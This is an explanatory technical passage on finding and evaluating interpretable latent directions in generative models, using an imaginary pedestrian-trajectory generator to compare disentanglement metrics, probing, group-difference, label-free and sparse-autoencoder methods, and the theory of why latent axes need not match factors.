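### Why finding a direction proves little

It is easy to show that some direction raises speed. For a short step $\alpha$ along $u$,

$$v(x, z + \alpha u) \approx v(x,z) + \alpha\, \nabla v \cdot u = v(x,z) + \alpha \lVert \nabla v \rVert \cos\theta.$$

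The gradient $\nabla v$ is the list of rates at which speed changes along each latent dimension, and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and $u$. Wherever the gradient is not zero, its direction has $\cos\theta = 1$ and so raises speed as steeply as possible, even if the latent space is completely disorganized.

Even a random direction will usually change the speed. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between the gradient and any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so by symmetry the squared cosine for a random direction averages $1/d$. In eight dimensions, the number in Social GAN's example script, the root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. If the steepest slope is 0.3 metres per second per unit, a typical random direction changes speed by about 0.11 metres per second per unit, and reversing the direction turns a decrease into an increase. About one random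 direction in six has a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5, so a researcher who tries twenty has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one with more than half the greatest possible effect.

Selectivity at a single point is almost as easy to achieve. Suppose the turn depends on both dimensions, as $h = 12\,z_1 + 16\,z_2$ degrees, and the formula for speed stays the same. The steepest direction for speed is still the first axis, but a unit step along it now also turns the walker by 12 degrees. A unit step along $(0.8, -0.6)$ adds 0.24 metres per second without changing the turn, because its two effects on the turn cancel. In eight dimensions, one can usually find a direction that raises speed while holding as many as seven other factors nearly constant over a short step. This fails only if the gradient of speed is a linear combination of the other factors' gradients.

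In the imaginary generator, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a direction that works for a short step also works for a long one. A real network's gradient changes from point to point and from scene to scene. The claim that a direction means "speed" therefore depends on how far the direction works, how selective it remains over that distance, and how consistently it works in scenes not used to find it. Consistency is especially informative because it rarely happens by chance. If the gradients in ten scenes were unrelated, a direction fixed in advance would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of raising speed in all ten.

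### One factor, one dimension

A direction can be an excellent control without lying along an axis, because a program can change several coordinates of $z$ as easily as one. Alignment with an axis matters mainly because it makes the control easier to find.

Mammen and colleagues tested alignment by probing each dimension separately. In their highway model, the single dimension that best predicted a vehicle's starting speed had an $R^2$ of 0.76, while all ten dimensions together reached 0.94, so that one dimension holds most of the linear information about starting speed. It also predicted final speed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.75. The dimension therefore mixes two factors if starting and final speed are counted separately, but it is nearly a clean match if the factor is the overall speed of the manoeuvre.

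Researchers have devised scores to summarise such patterns over all factors and dimensions at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, the score takes the latent dimension with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty, or entropy, $H$:

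$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{\text{best}}; f_k) - I(z_{\text{second}}; f_k)}{H(f_k)},$$

where $K$ is the number of factors. In practice, researchers have to sort continuous values into bins to estimate these quantities. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for example, used 10,000 points and 20 bins.

The gap is highest when each factor is stored in exactly one dimension. For the original walkers it is 1 if the binning is fine enough, because $z_1$ determines speed and $z_2$ carries no information about it. If we rotate the latent axes by 45 degrees, both dimensions carry the same amount of information about speed and the gap drops to 0, even though a linear probe would still predict both factors perfectly. Chen and colleagues intended this drop, since they regarded unaligned dimensions as a sign of entanglement.

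Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train one model per factor to predict that factor from the whole code, and use $R_{ij}$ for how important dimension $i$ was for predicting factor $j$.

- **Disentanglement** is high if each dimension matters for only one factor. With $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, the share of dimension $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, its score is $D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$. This is 1 if a single factor takes the whole share and 0 if all $K$ factors take equal shares.
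- **Completeness** is high if each factor needs only one dimension. The formula is the same, except that the shares run over the dimensions used for one factor.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.

Rotating the walkers' axes by 45 degrees reduces disentanglement and completeness to 0 but leaves informativeness perfect. On this example, the DCI scores and the mutual information gap lead to the same conclusion about alignment.

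The metrics disagree about angles. The gap measures something close to completeness, so it gives a low score to a factor that occupies two dimensions, even if those dimensions hold nothing else. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code that stores each angle as its cosine and sine. Its mutual information gap was 0.0, the worst possible score, while its DCI disentanglement was 1.0 and its completeness 0.7. This is a serious problem for heading, which is an angle. A single number would put 359 degrees and 1 degree at opposite ends of the scale, although they are almost the same heading. Two dimensions avoid this jump. Eastwood and Williams noted that a standard Gaussian code cannot accurately capture a factor on a circle in one dimension. When they trained models on pictures of a rotating teapot, several dimensions came to resemble functions such as the sine and cosine of its angle. A low gap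 for heading may therefore be a sign of a sensible code. Small turns, like those of the imaginary walkers, don't have this problem.

The opposite disagreement occurs when one dimension encodes both factors. If faster walkers in the data always turned further, the first dimension could determine both speed and turn and leave the second unused. The mutual information gap would then be 1, because the second dimension would carry no information about either factor, but the disentanglement of the first dimension would be 0. *FAVAE* (2019), a study of models for sequences, encountered this problem with simulated reaching movements. A strong training penalty pushed all the factors into one latent variable, which could make the gap large, so the researchers excluded such cases.

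The DCI scores also have weaknesses. One is that they depend on the prediction model. Eastwood and Williams' ordinary VAE had a disentanglement of 0.67 with a linear model and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Another is that overall disentanglement is an average weighted by each dimension's importance, so it can hide the fact that the code barely contains a factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a two-factor example in which one dimension fully captures its factor. The other dimension has a tenth as much importance, split nine to one between the two factors. Overall disentanglement is still 0.957 because the weak dimension gets little weight. Informativeness is meant to catch such omissions, so a disentanglement score is hard to interpret without it.

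A low mutual information gap is ambiguous too. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear model, the gap shrinks towards zero as the code loses information about the data. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that several dimensions encode the same factor or that none does. The score used also affects which model a researcher would choose. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of a VAE on each of two image datasets and ranked them by different scores. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

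Researchers usually compute these scores from the codes of existing examples, so the scores don't measure what the decoder does when $z$ moves. Pati and Lerch's three training methods had similar disentanglement scores but differed in how well their dimensions controlled the attributes. Pati and Lerch tested this by moving each attribute's dimension to six values for 1,024 melodies and recording which of the nine attributes changed. The method whose scale dimension had failed also changed more of the other attributes than the other two methods did. Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap in language models, where the features that had such low selectivity when raised came from sets with high DCI disentanglement.

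The scores can also miss a reversed sign. Suppose the two kinds of scene in the walker example are equally common, and both speed and $z_1$ are sorted into 20 equally filled bins. Knowing $z_1$ then narrows speed down to two bins, one for each kind of scene. That leaves one bit of uncertainty out of 4.3, so speed's term in the mutual information gap is 0.77. This is fairly high, even though increasing $z_1$ makes half the walkers faster and the other half slower. A random forest trained on the same latent vectors, without the kind of scene as an input, would predict about 1.2 metres per second for every walker and score close to 0.

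## How are meaningful directions found?

Researchers developed most of the standard methods for finding latent directions in 2019 and 2020 to edit the faces and animals that image GANs produced. The methods can also be applied to trajectories because they only need a generator that turns $z$ into an output. Some use labels, which give the known value of a factor, such as speed, for each example. Others find directions without labels, and a person then names them.

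The imaginary walkers make it possible to compare the methods. Take the version in which the turn depends on both latent dimensions:

$$v = 1.2 + 0.3\,z_1 \ \text{metres per second}, \qquad h = 12\,z_1 + 16\,z_2 \ \text{degrees}.$$

As before, the ideal speed control is the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which changes speed without changing the turn. A good method should return this direction or one close to it.

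### Fitting a probe or a boundary

Fitting a linear probe requires latent vectors paired with the speeds of their paths. For a GAN, these pairs are easy to produce by drawing $z$ at random, generating a path, measuring its speed, and repeating the process a few thousand times. Least squares then gives the weights in $\hat{v} = w \cdot z + b$, and the speed direction is $u = w / \lVert w \rVert$. For encoder codes, Mammen and colleagues used ridge regression, which also penalises large weights and so keeps them stable when latent dimensions are correlated.

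For the walkers, the probe again returns $w = (0.3, 0)$, so its speed direction is the first axis. Moving one unit along this axis also turns the walker by 12 degrees. The probe predicts speed perfectly but does not find the ideal control, because it was fitted to speed alone.

When $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and there are enough samples, the probe's direction $w$ equals the gradient of speed averaged over all values of $z$ (Stein's lemma). It is therefore the direction that raises speed fastest on average, though the same step can slow people down at some values of $z$. This result doesn't extend to encoder codes, which the decoder may partly ignore.

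For attributes that are either present or absent, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, fitted a separating hyperplane. This is a flat boundary through latent space, with smiling faces on one side, for example, and unsmiling faces on the other. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors of 512 numbers each.
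2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a separate network trained on labelled photographs.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, to 70 per cent of these faces.
5. Take the normal vector $n$, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and edit a face by generating from $z + \alpha n$.

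On PGGAN, a face generator, every boundary correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the extreme faces held back for testing. On the 480,000 faces that were not extreme, accuracy ranged from 75 per cent for age to 90 per cent for pose. The lower figures better indicate how well the boundaries classify typical faces, although some of the errors may come from the scoring network. Faces edited to lie more than about five units from the boundary no longer looked like the same person.

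Shen and colleagues also had a remedy for side effects. If two scores are linear in standard Gaussian noise, the correlation between them equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. For the walkers, the speed direction is $(1, 0)$ and the turn direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so both the cosine and the correlation are 0.6. In PGGAN, the cosine between the gender and eyeglasses directions was 0.52, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.47. To change one attribute without the other, they subtracted the part that the directions share:

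$$u = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2.$$

For the walkers, this gives $(0.64, -0.48)$, which points in the same direction as the ideal speed control, $(0.8, -0.6)$. The fix is exact here because both factors are linear in $z$. It also worked on many PGGAN faces. For instance, ageing a face had tended to make it look male, and the subtraction largely prevented this.

StyleGAN, another face generator, first converts $z$ into a second latent vector, $w$. The subtraction separated age from eyeglasses in the space of $z$, but not in the space of $w$. In the space of $w$, moving along the age direction added eyeglasses even though the two directions were almost perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract and the result hardly changed. A small angle between two directions is evidence that moving along one will also change the other's attribute, but this can happen even when they are perpendicular.

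*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of this work, measured side effects directly by rescoring 2,000 faces after each edit. Moving along PGGAN's eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 but the male score by 0.37. The boundary behind this direction had classified 96 per cent of the held-out extreme faces correctly. Moving along the eyeglasses direction also raised the age score by 0.19, while moving along the age direction raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.08.

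### Taking the difference between groups

A simpler method is to average the latent vectors of fast walkers, average those of slow walkers, and subtract:

$$d = \bar{z}_{\text{fast}} - \bar{z}_{\text{slow}}.$$

Finding a direction by subtracting one group's average from another's requires no training. Among the imaginary walkers, the average $z_1$ is 0.80 in the faster half and −0.80 in the slower half, while the average $z_2$ is zero in both. The difference is $(1.60, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the probe and has the same side effect of 12 degrees per unit.

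The two methods agree here because the noise dimensions are independent. The dimensions of encoder codes and hidden activations are usually correlated, and in that case either method can be better. Suppose faster walkers in the dataset also tend to have a high $z_2$, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two dimensions. The probe still returns the first axis, but the group difference becomes $(1.60, 0.80)$, which includes some of the second dimension even though it has no effect on speed.

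Suppose instead that a network's first activation is speed plus some disturbance, and its second is the disturbance alone. A probe can recover speed exactly by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is $(0.71, -0.71)$. But when only speed changes, only the first activation changes. The group difference correctly points along the first activation alone, because fast and slow walkers have the same average disturbance. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same distinction, taken from brain imaging, between weights that are good for detecting a signal and the direction of the signal itself, which may differ.

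*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, includes a variant that takes the difference between medians, which a few extreme examples hardly affect. For a factor with more than two values, *MAxBench* (2026) takes the differences between every pair of group averages and keeps the few directions that account for most of those differences. This could suit heading, because left, straight, right and U-turn may not lie along one line.

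Taş and Wagner built what they call control vectors for motion predictors from differences between groups of recorded movements. They sorted the movements into classes with fixed thresholds, such as low or high speed and left or right turns. They then subtracted the hidden activations of examples in one class from those of examples in the opposite class and summarised the differences with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. At prediction time, they multiplied the control vector by a chosen strength and added it to the predictor's hidden activations.

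Using the first principal component instead of the average can give the wrong direction. If we pair each fast walker at random with a slow one and subtract the slow walker's $z$, the differences average $(1.60, 0)$, with a variance of 0.73 along the first axis and 2 along the second. Standard PCA subtracts this average first, and with it the difference between fast and slow walkers, so it returns the second axis. Moving along that axis turns a walker by 16 degrees per unit and doesn't change its speed. If we swap the order in a random half of the pairs, the average becomes zero, the variance along the first axis rises to 3.27, and PCA returns the first axis.

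PCA also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so someone has to check which way corresponds to higher speed. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign by majority vote over labelled examples. It cites earlier evidence that the difference of averages often recovers directions better than PCA does.

### Imitating a known edit

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, needed neither labels nor groups. They started from edits that a program can make to any picture, such as zooming in or making it brighter. They then searched for a latent direction $w$ that makes the generator produce the edited picture by itself:

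$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[ \big\lVert G(z + \alpha w) - \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

An equivalent edit for a trajectory is to lengthen every step of the path by the same percentage, which makes the walker faster but keeps the shape of the route. Suppose that for the imaginary walkers this edit adds 0.3 metres per second at $\alpha = 1$ and leaves the turn unchanged. The only exact solution is $w = (1, -0.75)$, because the second dimension then cancels the 12 degrees contributed by the first. This vector points in the ideal direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$. Imitation finds it without a separate correction because the edited path has both the new speed and the original turn.

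However, the generator may be unable to imitate the edit. Jahanian and colleagues worked mainly with BigGAN, which generates pictures in a thousand categories, and learned one direction per edit for use across all categories. The colour direction could turn red sports cars blue, but it didn't work on fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the training pictures. Zooming in on a cat stopped having any effect after a certain point. In general, they could shift an attribute further if it varied more in the training data. A speed direction is likely to have similar limits. If a model was trained on people strolling past a hotel, there may be no latent direction that leads to a sprint.

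They also tried curved routes through latent space, where a neural network computes each small step from the current position. Straight lines worked just as well, which is encouraging for the search for directions, though the edits were simple.

### Searching without labels

Standard Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so its distribution does not reveal which directions matter. Label-free methods therefore analyze how the generator transforms the noise.

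GANSpace, by Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), *GANSpace*, applies PCA to the generator's activations. For BigGAN, the steps are:

1. Draw many latent vectors $z_j$ and record the activations $y_j$ of an early layer.
2. Run PCA on the activations, which gives each sample a coordinate $x_j^k$ on the $k$-th principal component.
3. Find the latent direction that goes with this component by least squares, $u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\, x_j^k - z_j \rVert^2$.
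4. Generate pictures along $u_k$ and let a person decide what it does.

For StyleGAN, running PCA on the second latent vector, $w$, is enough. In a StyleGAN2 model with 512 latent dimensions, the largest changes in viewpoint and layout were confined to roughly the first 20 components. Several components mixed factors. One turned the head but also changed the apparent gender, and the researchers obtained a purer rotation by applying the change only to the first three layers. They chose such layers by hand. The same component could also have different meanings in different categories. A direction that made BigGAN's pictures bluer might mean winter in one category and night in another.

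Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did away with sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, looks only at the generator's first layer, which computes $y = Az + b$. A step $\alpha n$ in latent space changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$ wherever it starts, so they looked for the directions that change $y$ most:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\lVert n \rVert = 1} \lVert A n \rVert^2.$$

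The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, or the leading right singular vectors of $A$. A computer finds them in less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) showed that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights. If the noise is standard Gaussian and GANSpace uses the output of the same linear layer, SeFa and GANSpace return the same directions, apart from any rescaling of the weights.

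SeFa would be easy to run on Social GAN. The noise forms part of the decoder's first hidden state, so $A$ is the block of decoder weights that multiplies the noise. The example script uses eight noise values, which gives eight directions. But these weights describe only the first of up to twelve updates, and a large change in the hidden state may not produce a large change in the path.

The Jacobian avoids this problem because it covers the whole generator. It is the table of rates at which each output changes with each latent dimension:

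$$J_{ik} = \frac{\partial G_i}{\partial z_k}.$$

The Jacobian's leading right singular vector is the latent direction that changes the output most over a short step. Suppose the output is a walker's position after 4.8 seconds, and each walker turns at the start. A walker at the average speed covers 5.76 metres in that time. In the original version of the generator, where the first dimension controls only speed and the second only the turn, a unit of $z_1$ moves the endpoint 1.44 metres forwards, and $z_2$ moves it sideways at a rate of 2.01 metres per unit. The Jacobian method therefore correctly returns the turn axis first and the speed axis second.

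In the version where the turn depends on both dimensions, the Jacobian at the same point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 0 \\ 1.21 & 1.61 \end{pmatrix},$$

with forward movement in the top row and sideways movement in the bottom row. The leading singular vector is $(0.79, 0.62)$, and a unit step along it adds 0.24 metres per second and 19 degrees. The other is $(0.62, -0.79)$, which adds 0.19 metres per second and turns the walker by 5 degrees the other way. Both directions change both factors. This was unavoidable, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, while the direction that changes only speed, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is not perpendicular to the one that changes only the turn, $(0, 1)$.

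Even in the original version, the order of the directions depends on the walker's speed, because a turn moves the endpoint less when the walker is slower. At 0.86 metres per second, a unit of either dimension moves the endpoint by 1.44 metres, so every direction has an equal effect and the choice of singular vectors is arbitrary. Below that speed, the speed axis comes first, so an engineer who labelled the first direction "turn" after looking at fast walkers would be wrong about slow ones. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, describe an earlier method that recomputes the Jacobian at every step and follows a curve. They note that this takes a lot of computation and that the curves typically mix effects such as lighting and geometry.

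All of these methods rank directions by the size of their effect, so they can miss a factor that matters to people but changes the output only slightly. Shen and Zhou found no separate direction for eyeglasses, which they attributed to glasses being a small variation. The closest match raised the eyeglasses score by 0.09, but it raised the male score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. In a trajectory model, these methods might likewise miss brief braking.

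In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced GANSpace's PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. They found that this gave better and less entangled edits. The change can only help where the activations are not Gaussian, since every rotation of standard Gaussian noise has independent coordinates.

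Voynov and Babenko took a different approach and trained the directions. They kept the generator fixed and started with a set of candidate directions $a_1, \ldots, a_K$. In each training step, a program picks one direction $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$, and generates a picture before and after the step. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both pictures and guesses the direction and the step size. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to minimise

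$$\mathbb{E}\big[ L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\, \lvert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon} \rvert \big],$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong guesses about the direction. Each direction must have length one. Otherwise training could make the steps so long that every picture turned into the same one, which would be easy to recognise but useless. The term for the step size discourages such collapsed directions too.

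This favors directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Like Ding and colleagues' measure, it would accept one direction for "faster and further left" and another for "faster and further right". Voynov and Babenko tested whether the directions were interpretable by asking eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction worked consistently and changed a single, easily described factor. The table gives the average share of directions that passed.

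| Images | Random directions | Latent axes | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BigGAN's categories | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Trained directions were much better than random ones for the digits and anime faces, but only slightly better for celebrity faces. In BigGAN, the axes of the latent space were nearly as good as the trained directions. A count of interpretable directions therefore means little without the same count for random directions and for the axes.

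Naming a direction is also easier for trajectories than for pictures. An engineer can measure how speed, turning and braking change along each candidate direction, rather than judging by eye, and name the direction after whichever changes most. But with many candidates and many factors, some matches will be accidental, so the engineer needs to check each label in new scenes.

### Sparse autoencoders

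PCA and SeFa return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A network might use more directions than that, as long as only a few are active at a time. For example, two activations could encode braking, turning left and turning right as three directions 120 degrees apart. PCA can return only two perpendicular directions, so it would miss at least one behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. The encoder takes a list of activations $a$ and computes a strength $f_j$ for every direction, and the decoder adds the directions up:

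$$f = \sigma(W a + c), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Here $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions $d_j$ are learned, and researchers call each pair of a strength and a direction a feature. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the strengths to zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations under a rule that keeps most features inactive:

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

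Taş and Wagner used one such rule, the second term, which penalizes the total strength of the features. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to driving planners and instead kept only the $k$ strongest features for each input. Other sparse autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero.

With three features, a sparse autoencoder could assign one to each behaviour in the example, but sparsity does not guarantee one factor per feature. Suppose drivers often brake and turn left together, with a strength of 1 for each. Two separate features would add 2 to the total strength. Because their directions are 120 degrees apart, their sum has length 1, so a single feature for "braking into a left turn" would add only 1. If the autoencoder has a feature to spare, using it for this combination reduces the penalty. Speed is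 also not guaranteed a single feature, because the penalty is designed for behaviours that are usually absent, and every moving vehicle has a speed.

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. For language models, another language model often writes the label. Driving data allow a more direct check. Motzkus and Bernhard also computed how strongly each feature correlates with the vehicle's velocity, acceleration and driving command.

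To steer with a feature, a researcher can add a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations, or fix the feature's strength at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen did the latter, and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct so that this error would not affect the output. The result simplifies to

$$a' = a + (\alpha - f_j)\, d_j.$$

Fixing a feature is therefore also a step along its direction, and the size of the step depends on how active the feature already was. Setting $\alpha = 0$ switches the feature off. Taş and Wagner instead took the first principal component of the differences between their autoencoders' sparse codes and used the decoder to convert it into an ordinary control vector, so they did not need the autoencoder at prediction time.

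### Which method works best?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these methods on two language models with 500 concepts. Methods that use labels had 144 examples per concept. In the detection test, each method scored new texts for a concept. The result is the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations while it answered unrelated instructions. Another language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall rating is their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low.

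| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
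| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. This is strong evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer. The difference between averages did well on both tests compared with the other simple methods, but was still far behind the direction trained specifically to steer.

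Jørgensen and Hansen argued that this comparison underestimated sparse autoencoders. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Several groups of features then steered about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. Asking the model in words still worked better, but it also scored higher than it had in a comparison with the old labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the features that best matched a tag. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well once correctly labelled, but not that an autoencoder will contain a good feature for whichever factor an engineer needs.

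Evidence from outside language models supports the same conclusion. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a sparse autoencoder separated two properties that PCA had merged into one direction. But no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for the error in a particle's estimated direction, which a linear probe could predict with a detection score of 0.925. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, cites earlier findings that group averages steer better than trained probes and that autoencoder features offer limited steering.

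A program can measure speed and heading on any generated path, so labels for them are easy to produce. This removes the main reason to prefer a label-free method, and makes group differences or imitating an edited path better choices. Label-free methods are more useful for finding behaviours that nobody thought to measure. For example, Voynov and Babenko came across a direction in BigGAN that removed the background from pictures, and used it to produce training data for a program that picks out the main object in a photograph.

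## Why might no latent axis match a factor?

Common training objectives do little to give speed and turning a latent axis each, so the methods in the last section have to search the trained model for a speed direction. Some behaviours also can't fit on a single axis, however the model is trained.

### The same paths from a rotated latent space

In the original version of the imaginary generator, a walker's speed is $v = 1.2 + 0.3\,z_1$ metres per second and the turn is $h = 20\,z_2$ degrees.

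Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and call the new coordinates $a$ and $b$, so that $z_1 = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. A second generator that produces the same path at each rotated point has

$$v = 1.2 + 0.21\,(a - b), \qquad h = 14\,(a + b).$$

Each axis now changes both speed and turning.

The two generators produce exactly the same population of walkers, so we couldn't tell from any number of recorded walks which generator is right. This is because a standard two-dimensional Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. With both generators, speeds have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, turns have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and speed and turn are independent.

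Training objectives don't favor particular latent axes either. Neither the GAN objective nor Social GAN's variety loss depends on which $z$ produced which path. For VAEs, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) that the log-likelihood and its lower bound stay the same if the encoder's output distribution rotates and the decoder undoes the rotation. The decoder usually needs no extra capacity for this, because if its first layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix, that matrix can absorb the rotation.

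Social GAN is a partial exception because its noise forms part of the decoder's first hidden state, and the decoder applies the same weights to every later hidden state. Changing those weights to absorb a rotation would therefore alter the later steps too. This could favour some axes over others, but there is no evident reason for those to be the axes of speed and turning.

In another respect, a predictor has more freedom than the imaginary generator, because it also receives the observed past. It could rotate the latent space by a different angle for each past without changing the distribution of futures for any of them. If the angles for two scenes differ by 180 degrees, a latent step that speeds people up in one scene slows them down in the other. A predictor can therefore fit the recorded trajectories well even if a direction's effect changes from scene to scene.

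Within one scene, a rotation still leaves a direction that tracks speed, which for the second generator is $(0.71, -0.71)$ in the coordinates $a$ and $b$. Other changes leave no such direction. Suppose we turn each latent vector about the origin by 90 degrees for every unit of its distance from the origin. Those distances don't change, so the Gaussian cloud and the population of walkers are again unchanged. But along the first new axis, the speed is now 1.2 metres per second at the origin, 1.2 one unit out, 0.6 two units out and 1.2 three units out. Along any straight line through the origin, the speed returns to 1.2 within two units of the origin, so it doesn't change monotonically along any such line. A real network probably wouldn't learn such a complicated function when a simple one fits equally well. If so, the reason is the network's bias toward simple functions, since the objective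 favours neither function.

### The impossibility theorem

An older version of this problem arises in independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), the rotation cannot be determined in a linear model with Gaussian sources, but it can with non-Gaussian ones. For instance, if two independent latent dimensions are each uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, so we can identify the axes from the square's orientation.

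This remedy fails for flexible nonlinear models. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned the problem into a theorem about disentanglement. Take any latent vector $z$ with two or more independent continuous dimensions. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while every new coordinate depends on every old one:

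$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

The proof constructs these functions by turning any such distribution into a Gaussian:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which gives independent uniform values.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries.
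4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1 to return to the original distribution.

The generators $G(z)$ and $G(f^{-1}(z))$ then produce the same population of trajectories. If each latent axis of the first controls one factor, each axis of the second affects all of them. A method that receives only the trajectories can't distinguish the two generators, so its conclusions about the axes can't be correct for both.

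When the latent values are uniform, the construction also turns straight lines into curves. Suppose the first dimension sets speed and the second, which sets the turn, stays at 0.84. As the first dimension rises through 0.02, 0.16, 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98, the construction with a 45-degree rotation in step 3 maps the points to roughly (0.02, 0.24), (0.08, 0.50), (0.24, 0.76), (0.50, 0.92) and (0.76, 0.98). These points lie on a curve, so changing only speed means following a curve in the new latent space.

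The theorem proves that an equally good entangled model exists, but not that training will find it. It concerns only axes, so a usable direction may exist even where no axis matches a factor. It also doesn't apply when training uses labels or other additional information. Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. They concluded that disentanglement needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data.

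### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods had useful biases in practice. They used seven sets of images with known factors, including images of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. On each set, they trained six variants of the VAE designed to encourage disentanglement, using six strengths of each variant's extra penalty and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All the models had ten latent dimensions, and the researchers scored each one with six measures, including the mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement.

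The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and Locatello and colleagues attributed the remaining 41 per cent to the random seed. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. An engineer who trains one model and finds a latent axis that tracks speed therefore has little reason to expect the next run to produce one.

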